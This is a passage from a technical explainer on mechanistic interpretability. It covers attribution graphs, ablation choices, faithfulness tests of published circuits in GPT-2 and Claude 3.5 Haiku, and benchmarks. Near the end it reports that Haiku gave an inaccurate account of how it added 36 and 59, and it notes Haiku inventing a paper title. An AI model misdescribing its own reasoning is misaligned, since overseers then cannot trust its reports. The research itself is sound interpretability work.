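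$$a_s\,a_t\left(v_t^{\top}W_O^{h}W_V^{h}\,v_s\right)\alpha^{h}$$

where $\alpha^{h}$ is the head's attention weight between the two positions.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed two steps. At the first "Sally", some heads match a "first name" feature with a "title before a name" feature at "Aunt", and copy to "Sally" the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, so they attend to "Sally" and copy it. When Kamath and colleagues weakened the "name of an aunt or uncle" features on "Sally", only in the calculation of those heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names.

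The researchers had to make this change in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many, probably because other heads otherwise take over when the usual ones stop. A head with such a backup can be part of the mechanism even if ablating it alone has little effect.

Sometimes most of the explanation lies in which attention heads carry the arrows. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Both graphs show strong arrows from features on "banana", and the differences between those features don't explain the two answers. But the arrows pass through different heads, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. A graph that adds up all the heads hides this difference. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in the signal that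 determines where these heads attend changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

The repair has drawbacks. Its features come from the residual stream instead of a transcoder, so arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for inputs very close to the prompt. Softmax makes the attention each position gets depend on the scores of all the positions, and explaining one position's score doesn't explain why the others scored lower. Kamath and colleagues also left out the effect of word order on attention. For the World War II question, they found a "correct answer" feature that draws attention to option B, but error nodes kept them from finding out how the model computes it.

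Other groups have replaced or retrained the attention layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) use thousands of simpler heads to imitate an attention layer. Few of these heads are active at once, and each writes in a single direction. OpenMOSS uses them as the attention nodes in its graphs. The public version for Qwen3-1.7B also lists the pairs of features that lead each node to attend where it does, according to *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026).

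*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that makes a model's attention sparse. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads than ordinary GPT-2, and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads, to account for 90% of the attribution through attention. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) offers a simpler way to divide attention scores among features. The method also measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

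Explaining a head's attention on one prompt doesn't reveal its general rule. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a head in Haiku that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The feature pairs they found on individual examples suggested that it does this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

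Many recent graphs still freeze attention, including Hanna and Ameisen's. *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) also freezes it in its graphs of a model that handles both images and text. Readers should therefore check whether a graph explains attention before interpreting a missing arrow.

### Inactive features

If a source is inactive, $a_s$ is zero, so every arrow from it is also zero, however large the weight. By default, attribution graphs leave out inactive features, which keeps the graphs manageable.

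But an inactive feature can be part of the explanation. In Haiku, features for familiar people and things suppress "can't answer" features. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, Haiku answers partly because its "can't answer" features are off. The graph omits those features and the arrows that would show what turned them off.

Ameisen and colleagues found this mechanism by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" and studying the features that were active in either case. This works well but requires guessing which contrast matters. They suggest searching more generally for inactive features that a single ablation would switch on.

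### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the arrows' signs and scale the arrows into each node so that they sum to 1. If *N* is the resulting matrix, $N^2$ gives the strength of all two-step paths, $N^3$ that of all three-step paths, and so on. Total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I$$

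The algorithm ranks nodes by their influence on the output and by default keeps those that account for about 80% of the total. It then keeps the arrows that account for about 98% of the influence in the remaining graph. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the arrows. The researchers call the thresholds arbitrary and say they chose them by hand to keep the graphs readable without losing important paths.

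For a prompt in which the model completes an acronym, they compared four node thresholds:

| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens instead of error nodes, with more weight on nodes that strongly influence the output. Pruned nodes count as errors. At the default setting, 30% of this weighted input comes from sources that the diagram doesn't explain. The score doesn't measure whether the circuit includes every part that the network uses, which is a stricter sense of completeness.

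A stricter measure, the replacement score, counts only whole paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. An error node partway along a path lowers the completeness score a little, but it removes the whole path from the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues drew two graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", one from a cross-layer transcoder and one from ordinary transcoders. The completeness scores were almost the same, at 0.80 and 0.78, but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37.

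Yang and colleagues instead drop any arrow whose weight is below a small cut-off, whatever its influence on the output. Their rule would keep a strong arrow into a node that barely affects the output, whereas Ameisen and colleagues' rule would probably remove the arrow.

The simplified drawings in published papers leave out even more. Ameisen and colleagues omit features they consider necessary but boring, such as "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. They did not measure how much of the model's behaviour the simplified drawings account for, so the scores in the table don't apply to those drawings.

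### Weights that hold across prompts

Unlike an attribution graph, a diagram for all prompts needs weights that don't change, but $w_{s\to t}$ depends on the attention pattern. The fixed part is the influence that travels straight through the residual stream at one position. Researchers call it the virtual weight:

$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell} d_s^{\,\ell}\Big)\cdot e_t$$

The sum covers the layers that the source writes to before the target reads.

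Many large virtual weights do nothing. Because of superposition, the features' vectors can't all be perpendicular, so almost every pair has some virtual weight. If two features are never active together, a positive weight between them is interference and has no effect. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the largest virtual weights connected it to features with no clear relation to games.

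One correction multiplies each weight by a measure of how strongly the source is active when the target is:

$$V_{st}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}$$

The expectations are averages over a large body of text. If the two features are never active together, the corrected weight is zero. But a large negative weight may be the reason they are never active together, so the correction can also delete real inhibition. Restricting the diagram to a narrow domain works better. Among features active on two-digit addition, most virtual weights made sense. For example, features for "6 + 9" feed features for numbers ending in 5.

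Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, propose a more direct test. They remove a weight and count it as interference if the network's predictions don't get worse. In one experiment, they trained two small networks from different random starting points to store 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful weights were all clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. Testing every weight by removing it would take far too much computation in a large model.

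It's also unclear whether researchers should ignore interference. It may contribute to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Olah and colleagues think interference is probably safe to ignore for alignment but say they are not fully convinced.

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a 2026 study from Anthropic, found interference in a trained one-layer transformer. The largest weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training text. When the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE", its direct path, attention layer and MLP layer each give the highest score to a different wrong token, but the model outputs the correct final "E" because all three score it fairly highly. The biggest arrow into the output would therefore be a poor guide to the model's answer.

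This model has 2.9 million parameters, which expand to about 331 million virtual weights when written out in full. Removing the 70% of virtual weights that affect the output least raised the model's prediction error by only 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.1 nats. But the weights that improve predictions still outnumber the model's original parameters, so interference explains only part of why diagrams for all prompts are so large.

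### What replaces an ablated part

When researchers use ablation to decide which arrows to draw, the diagram also depends on the replacement value. For example, a network might output $h_1 + h_2$. On the task's inputs, $h_1$ varies and $h_2$ is always 10, but on other inputs $h_2$ can be −40. To decide whether to draw an arrow from $h_2$ to the output, researchers ablate $h_2$ on an input where $h_1$ is 7.

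| Replacement for $h_2$ | Value | Output | Arrow from $h_2$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 10 | 17 | |
| Zero | 0 | 7 | Yes |
| Mean over the task's inputs | 10 | 17 | No |
| Value from another task input (resampling) | 10 | 17 | No |
| Mean over a wider set, with $h_2=-40$ on half the inputs | −15 | −8 | Yes |

All of these results are correct. Zero ablation tests whether the output depends on $h_2$ being present. Mean ablation and resampling within the task test whether it depends on how $h_2$ varies across task inputs. A diagram without $h_2$ gives the correct output as long as $h_2$ stays at 10. On an input where $h_1$ is 7 and $h_2$ is −40, it would give 17, but the network outputs −33.

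Miller and colleagues found a close parallel in a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. At each position, the model calculates what share of the preceding characters are the letter x. Its second attention layer receives an edge directly from the token embeddings, but uses only the information about position. Because that information is the same for every text, resampling leaves it intact and the edge looks unnecessary, whereas zero ablation destroys it and makes the edge look essential.

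An earlier comparison of search algorithms included this edge in the "true" circuit. The algorithms used resampling, or an approximation of it, so they were penalized for leaving the edge out. When Miller and colleagues had all the algorithms search for edges and scored them against the edges that matter under resampling, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

They then examined the best-known circuit of attention heads, which helps GPT-2 complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The score is the percentage of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John" that remains after ablating everything outside the circuit:

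$$\frac{F_{\text{correct}}-F_{\text{incorrect}}}{M_{\text{correct}}-M_{\text{incorrect}}}\times 100$$

*F* stands for the logits of the ablated model and *M* for those of the full model. Comparing them tests how faithfully the circuit reproduces the full model's outputs. The paper that introduced the circuit had reported 87% faithfulness, using mean ablation of nodes, with the means taken over similar sentences containing three different names.

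Ablating edges instead of nodes gave much higher scores. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating parts at every token position instead of only the positions the circuit specifies. Some combinations scored above 100%, meaning that the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the whole model does, and others scored below 0%. The combination closest to the discoverers' description of the circuit, which ablates edges at specified positions, had a median well above 100%.

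The score also depends on whether the preferences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the full model's preference is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1. Averaging the preferences first gives 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. Averaging the two percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. The original score used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores with the second. Scores for single sentences also varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so a good average can hide poor matches on individual sentences.

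Miller and colleagues list six choices in any such test: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; what value to substitute; which token positions to change; whether to remove information or restore it; and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. Seven earlier studies each used a different combination. Some of these choices have a right answer. If a circuit is made of edges, the test should be on edges, and if it specifies token positions, the test should be at those positions. The right replacement value depends on the research question. Zero ablation suits a study that covers how GPT-2 decides to produce a name at all, while mean ablation suits one that covers only how it picks the right name.

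Researchers have continued to use different replacements since 2024. Gao and colleagues froze nodes at their average activity, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set individual weights to zero. Ameisen and colleagues often reversed a feature's sign because setting it to zero might not change the output enough. Hanna and Ameisen set features to zero in some tests and multiplied them by five in others.

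Attribution graphs have become more uniform because several groups now use the same software and report the same scores. For example, the 2025 overview by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoder designs by their average replacement score on 260 prompts. But researchers calculate this score from the graph, without ablating anything in the original network.

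## How a diagram is tested against the network

A score calculated from a graph can't show whether the original network works the way the graph suggests. To find out, researchers have to run the network, usually with some parts changed, and compare the results with the diagram. They may be checking for any of four properties:

- The diagram gives the same outputs as the network.
- An intervention on part of the diagram has the same effects as the corresponding intervention on the network.
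- The diagram is complete, meaning that it includes every part the network uses for the behaviour.
- The diagram is minimal, meaning that it includes no part the network doesn't use for the behaviour.

Researchers use "faithfulness" to mean either matching the network's outputs or matching the effects of interventions on the network, and a diagram can do one without the other.

Suppose a network receives an input *x*, which is 0 or 1. Parts A and B each copy *x*, and the network outputs 1 if either copy is 1. Part C calculates something that has no effect on the output. To remove a part, researchers set it to 0. Here are four possible diagrams, with completeness and minimality judged by their nodes alone:

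| Diagram | Same outputs | Same effects of interventions | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* → A → output | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| *x* → A → B → output | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| *x* → A, B and C; A and B → output | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| *x* → A and B; A and B → output | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four diagrams give the right output for both inputs, so comparing outputs can't distinguish them. Setting A to 0 while *x* is 1 is more informative. The network still outputs 1, because B still copies *x*, but the output falls to 0 in both the diagram without B and the chain from A to B. The chain has the right nodes, but its arrow from A to B doesn't exist in the network.

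A diagram can also correctly predict how much an intervention changes the network's output while getting the output itself wrong. If the network added a constant 5 to its output and the diagram left this out, every output it predicted would be 5 too low, but every change it predicted would be correct.

Minimality is harder to test than it looks. Removing either A or B alone from the correct diagram changes nothing, so each seems unnecessary. A researcher has to remove A first to see that B matters.

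### The indirect object circuit

*Interpretability in the Wild*, by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), gives a similar example, with two identical circuits running in parallel. The paper introduced the GPT-2 circuit that Miller and colleagues re-examined, and its tests became the model for much later work.

The task, indirect object identification, is to finish sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name, in this case "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of 100,000 such sentences. The logit difference between the two names averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable.

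The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works in three steps. At the second "John", some heads attend to the first "John" and mark the name as a repeat. At the end of the sentence, other heads use this information to make the "name mover" heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend mainly to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the logits. They replaced a head's direct input to a later component with the input it gave on a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how much the preference for "Mary" fell. To check the label "name mover", they fed names through each of these heads. More than 95% of the time, the name was among the five tokens the head promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

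To compare the circuit's output with the full model's, Wang and colleagues ablated every attention head outside the circuit and measured the average logit difference that remained. The full model's average was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit kept 87% of it. They left the MLP layers intact, and the model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, so the circuit explains only what the attention heads contribute.

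For completeness, the circuit and the model had to stay similar after losing the same heads:

$$\left|F(C\setminus K) - F(M\setminus K)\right| \text{ should be small for every } K\subseteq C$$

The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences. But when the researchers built up a subset one head at a time to make the difference as large as possible, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the full model's logit difference. (The faithfulness score is also 87%, by coincidence.) The network can therefore do much of the task in ways the circuit leaves out. The circuit includes some backup heads, which take over when the name movers fail, but the subsets with the largest differences mixed several kinds of heads, and the researchers did not explain them.

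A circuit can match the model's output closely and still be incomplete. A simpler circuit left out the backup heads and the heads that work against the right name, yet its outputs differed from the model's by only 0.1. Removing whole classes of heads showed that it was less complete than the full circuit, but the search for the worst subsets found similarly large differences for both circuits.

To test minimality, the researchers looked, for each head, for a set of other heads whose removal would make that head matter. With that set removed, removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value in every case. This is a low threshold, and some heads barely met it.

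The researchers also used the diagram to design inputs that would make the intact model fail. If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name should cause more errors. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% on ordinary sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%, so the added length was not the cause. This is good evidence that the proposed mechanism is roughly right, because the test involves no ablation. But people could have thought of such passages without the circuit, and some heads attend to the second "Mary", a behavior the diagram doesn't cover.

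### Testing the labels

A circuit diagram can include the right heads but misdescribe what they do. *Causal Scrubbing*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, offers a way to test such descriptions. Any explanation of a circuit implies that some activations are interchangeable. For example, if a head signals only whether a name is a repeat, its activity on one sentence should be interchangeable with its activity on any other sentence where the answer is the same. Researchers make all the swaps that the explanation allows and check whether the behaviour persists. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong or leaves out something that matters.

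Redwood Research used causal scrubbing to refine an explanation of induction in a small language model and to study how another model checks whether parentheses balance. The *Causal scrubbing* appendix defines the behaviour being explained as an average over a distribution of inputs. An explanation can therefore pass even if it makes the model perform better than it actually does on some inputs and worse on others.

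### Stricter tests of published circuits

By 2024, researchers had proposed enough circuits to compare them. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, tested six, each defined as a set of edges. Two came from transformers compiled from known programs, one of which reverses a sequence while the other calculates the share of its characters that are x. The other four came from trained models:

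- the indirect object circuit;
- a "greater-than" circuit, with which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73;
- an induction circuit in a small transformer;
- a "docstring" circuit in a small transformer, which predicts the next variable name in the documentation of a Python function.

The researchers designed three strict tests. For equivalence, the circuit should score higher than the full model on 40% to 60% of inputs. For independence, the scores of the network that remains after the circuit is removed should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. For minimality, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed single edges from them. Removing any edge of the original circuit should have a bigger effect than removing at least 90% of these random edges.

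| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled: share of x | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Compiled: reversal | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits show that a correct circuit can pass all three tests. None of the circuits from trained models passed the equivalence test, and both GPT-2 circuits failed all three. The passes also call for some caution, because a circuit passes equivalence or independence when the test fails to detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss real differences.

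The GPT-2 circuits still matched the model more closely than random circuits did, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. But the researchers could remove about half of the edges in the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, without making the match worse. This doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that every head matters. They tested whole heads, which can be necessary even if some of their edges are not, and they could remove other heads before testing each one.

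Another result casts doubt on the common practice of judging a circuit's importance by how much damage ablating it does. When the replacement values came from sentences with key words changed, ablating either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than ablating the entire model. This did not happen when the replacement values were zeros. Large damage may therefore reflect both the circuit's importance and the mixture of original and replaced activity created by ablating only part of the model.

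### The worst inputs

An average can hide sentences on which a circuit behaves nothing like the model. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for such sentences in three of the same circuits. For each task they combined 1,000 inputs with 1,000 other inputs that supplied the replacement values, which gave a million pairs. They then compared the model's probabilities for the next token, $M(v)$, with the circuit's, $C(v)$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

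$$D_{\text{KL}}(M\,\|\,C) = \sum_v M(v)\,\log\frac{M(v)}{C(v)}$$

The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and identical probabilities give zero.

| Circuit | Mean | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the average divergences are large. If the model were certain of one token, a divergence of 5.15 would mean that the circuit gave that token a probability of about 0.6%. This assumes natural logarithms, the usual choice.

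The indirect object circuit can still score 87% because that score compares only the logits of two names. A circuit can give "Mary" a much higher logit than "John" while giving both too little probability. The ablation by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also removed more information than usual, because their replacement sentences could differ in the place and the object as well as the names, while the usual ones differ only in the names.

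The failures follow patterns. On the indirect object task, many of the worst sentences involve a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the network outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. The data contained only eight kinds of object, so the circuit may also fail on others. On the docstring task, seven of the ten worst pairs took their replacement values from the same function, which has a variable called "file". The circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word was not in the actual input.

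The greater-than circuit held up best. Its most likely output matched the model's even on the ten worst pairs. Those pairs combined a late year such as 94, which allows few answers, with replacement values from a year ending in 01, which allows almost any answer. It still failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests. The circuit includes many unnecessary edges and doesn't reproduce the model's scores exactly, but it seldom gives a bad answer.

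Sampling gives only limited guarantees about these figures. With 1,000 independent samples, there is a 93% chance that the true 99th percentile lies below the sample's 99.5th percentile. The sample maximum gives no such guarantee about the true maximum, because a rarer sentence could always be worse. Ruling that out requires a proof that covers every input.

### Circuits made of features

An attention head often does several jobs, which makes even an accurate circuit of heads hard to interpret. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features from sparse autoencoders as nodes instead, in a small open model called Pythia-70M. They studied subject-verb agreement and scored the circuits' outputs by

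$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the average preference for one verb form over the other, *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit at its average activity, and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. A score of 1 means that the circuit has the same average preference as the model, and a score of 0 means that it does no better than having no circuit at all.

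A circuit of fewer than 100 feature nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. Removing a few of the feature nodes from the intact model destroyed its performance. Arora and colleagues have since found neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits, so the comparison with neurons is out of date.

The scores also depend on the autoencoders' error nodes, and performance fell sharply without those for the residual stream. Marks and colleagues left the earliest layers out of the test because features there respond to particular words, which may not occur in the test sentences.

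The circuit they interpreted in detail scored much lower. It covers sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete" and not "managers". To limit the number of nodes they had to label, the researchers kept only those with large effects. This left 86 nodes and a faithfulness score of 0.21, which means the circuit reproduces only about a fifth of the model's preference. The diagram's explanation is still easy to follow. The model detects whether the subject is singular or plural, and features that recognise the start of the relative clause help carry this information past the clause.

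### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, introduced in 2025, always match the network's output on the prompt they were built from, because their error nodes correct every mistake in the replacement model. They would match perfectly even if the transcoder output only zeros, because the error nodes would then contain the whole answer.

Suppose that a layer computes $x^2$ and its replacement computes $3x$. On a prompt where $x$ is 2, the layer outputs 4 and the replacement outputs 6, so the error node holds −2 and the corrected output is 4. If an intervention then raises $x$ to 3, the error node still holds −2, so the corrected replacement outputs 7 while the layer outputs 9. The match at 2 was therefore not evidence that the two calculations were alike.

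One way around this is to leave out the error nodes. When Ameisen and colleagues did so for the 18-layer model, their replacement's top token matched the original's on about half of a selected set of prompts. The test is demanding because a mistake in one layer can disrupt every later layer, but it still compares only the models' outputs.

The researchers ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activity of later features changed. The Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence calculated from the graphs was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked all the effects in the right order. The graphs are therefore a fairly good guide to which features affect which others most. However, the comparison ignored signs, so it didn't test whether the graphs correctly separate features that excite others from those that inhibit them.

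A broader test made the same change in the original model and in the error-corrected replacement, then compared the effects layer by layer. One layer later, the cosine similarity between the two effects was about 0.8 and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. The effects therefore pointed about 37 degrees apart. This is substantial agreement, because random directions in such a large space would be almost perpendicular, with a similarity near zero. The error is consistent with the similarity, since if both effects have length 1, the squared distance between them is $1+1-2\times0.8=0.4$.

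The agreement weakened over later layers. Predictions of the direction of an intervention's effects got gradually worse, while predictions of their size became badly wrong, possibly because the replacement model keeps its normalisation fixed. Transcoders with more features did slightly worse on direction and much worse on size, although they reconstruct the original model's activity more accurately. The researchers also froze attention in both models, so the test didn't measure differences in where the heads would attend after the intervention.

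Published graphs usually come with intervention experiments, but some of these could hardly fail. If a positive arrow runs from feature A to feature B, suppressing A with attention frozen lowers B through the same multiplication that gave the arrow its weight. The informative results are the effects further along the path, on the features that B affects and on the model's answer.

The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku has one route that works out the last digit and another that estimates the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, activity along the last-digit route fell, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This supports the claim that the routes are separate. Reversing the features for a number ending in 9 instead gave 91. The graph correctly showed that the last digit would change,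 but not what it would change to. Doubling the remaining digit would explain the 8 but not the 1, since 6 + 6 ends in 2.

The researchers usually changed several features at once, tried several ranges of layers, and used the range with the largest effect. These choices make it easier to confirm a graph. The researchers call this validation very coarse and say that an ideal graph would predict the effect of changing any feature, at any layer, on any other feature.

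In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) tested attribution graphs for FLUX.1, an image generator, in a more controlled way. In ten experiments, annotators answered a fixed question about images without knowing which were made with an intervention. The researchers also compared the graph with simpler ways to choose features. One experiment tried to overcome the model's tendency to give an object its usual colour. With the same total amount of change, features chosen from the graph succeeded more often than the target feature alone. They also destroyed the object less often than features chosen because they were active at the same time as the target. Without such comparisons, a successful intervention may show only that a strong push on related features changes the image. Each graph explains one feature at one step of image generation, so the blind test supports particular paths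 and not an account of the whole image.

### Benchmarks since 2025

Researchers had mostly tested their own circuits in their own ways, which made methods hard to compare. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which provides common tests for finding circuits and for finding where a network stores particular variables. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition based on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits and made notable gains, partly by combining the results of several methods. Only one team entered methods for locating variables, and it entered two.

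A circuit's faithfulness score on one set of sentences may not carry over to another, even within what looks like a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) revisited the indirect-object task in GPT-2, using an automatic method to find circuits with 5% of the model's edges. A circuit found on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three. A circuit found on the three-person sentences scored −0.85 on those same sentences.

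MIB's circuit scores measure how closely a circuit's outputs match the full model's. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that existing benchmarks test whether a method finds the right components, but not whether anyone has explained them correctly. It proposes a benchmark in which AI agents have to explain what a circuit's components do and how they work together. The benchmark builds on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits, so researchers can check the agents' explanations against correct answers, which they don't have for circuits in ordinary trained models.

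## What a tested diagram explains

How much a diagram explains depends on the question, even if the diagram includes the right components and passes its tests. Someone who asks why Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Austin" may want to know what steps led from the prompt to the answer, what would have changed the answer, or why the model said "Austin" rather than "Houston". A good diagram can help with all three questions, but it can't explain why training produced the mechanism, because it describes only the finished network.

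### Steps, changes and contrasts

Diagrams are most useful for finding steps that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. Lindsey and colleagues described to Haiku a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, severe pain in the upper right abdomen and mildly abnormal liver tests. When they asked which other symptom to check for, Haiku suggested visual disturbances. The prompt never mentions preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but the attribution graph contains features for it. These features get their strongest input from features for pregnancy and blood pressure, and they promote the answer.

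When the researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, Haiku suggested asking about decreased appetite, a symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders. The diagram already included these disorders as an alternative diagnosis, so it also gave a rough idea of what would happen if one of its steps were missing.

To explain why a model gave one answer and not another, researchers usually have to compare prompts. Asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the project, it answered that it couldn't name one with confidence. The difference involves features that represent familiar people and things and suppress "can't answer" features. Several of them were weakly active for Karpathy and none were for Batson. Activating them in the Batson prompt made Haiku invent an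 answer, and strongly suppressing them in the Karpathy prompt eventually made it refuse. Haiku apparently had enough information to recognise Karpathy's name but not to identify one of his papers.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku refuse to answer a question about Michael Jordan, although the diagram suggests that it should. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have interesting effects.

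### Possible and actual mechanisms

Philosophers of science distinguish how-possibly explanations, which describe a mechanism that could produce a behaviour, from how-actually explanations, which describe the mechanism that does. Many algorithms can give the same outputs, so a diagram that has only been shown to match a network's outputs is a how-possibly explanation. Interventions on the network can make it a how-actually explanation, at least for the steps they test.

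*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines a mechanism as a set of parts and activities organised to produce some phenomenon. The paper argues that behaviour, particularly unusual cases and patterns of error, can also help identify the mechanism. For example, the indirect object circuit suggested that repeating the other name would confuse GPT-2, and the intact model did make many more errors on such sentences.

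Williams and colleagues also argue that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and none of these is the only correct level at which to describe a mechanism. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. One behaviour can therefore have several good diagrams, provided they don't make false predictions about interventions.

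### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. The attribution graph shows that separate paths work out the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. This method differs from both recalling a memorised sum and adding the digits column by column and carrying the 1, as children learn at school.

The last-digit path begins with features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9. They activate the "6 + 9" lookup-table feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. The size path is less precise. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. A third path, of intermediate precision, also helps to estimate the sum.

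An approximate size and a last digit determine the answer if the estimate is off by less than 5, because only one whole number within that distance has the right last digit. For an estimate of 92, the candidates run from 88 to 96, and only 95 ends in 5. Features on each path raise the logits of the answers that fit them, so 95 gets support from both paths without the network checking the candidates one by one. The paths also meet in features for sums ending in 95.

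Which part of the graph explains an answer depends on the alternative you compare it with. The last-digit path explains why Haiku answered 95 and not 92, and the size path explains why it answered 95 and not 45. Other features, which the simplified drawings usually omit, detect that the prompt is about arithmetic and raise the logits of numbers in general. They explain why Haiku answered with a number at all.

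The interventions on the last digits left the size path mostly intact, and suppressing the approximate-size features did not affect the last-digit path. This supports the claim that the paths are separate, and it is evidence against the model using the column addition taught in school. In column addition, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones column, so disrupting the ones should also disrupt the tens, but the "near 92" features stayed active.

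The altered answers, 98 without "ends in 6" and 91 without "ends in 9", are weaker evidence. Doubling the remaining digit gives the correct last digit for 98 but not for 91. If each new last digit were picked at random from the nine wrong ones, at least one would match the doubling rule about 21% of the time. One match is therefore little reason to believe the rule, and the researchers advise against reading much into it. Both answers would also fit column addition, because 9 + 9 and 6 + 5 each carry a 1. The case for separate paths therefore rests on the activity inside the model.

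When the researchers asked Haiku how it got 95, it described a different method, in which it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is a how-possibly explanation, because the graph for the answer in that longer conversation contained the same kinds of addition features as the graph for the short prompt. Haiku probably learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, whereas it learned to add by being trained to predict the right number.

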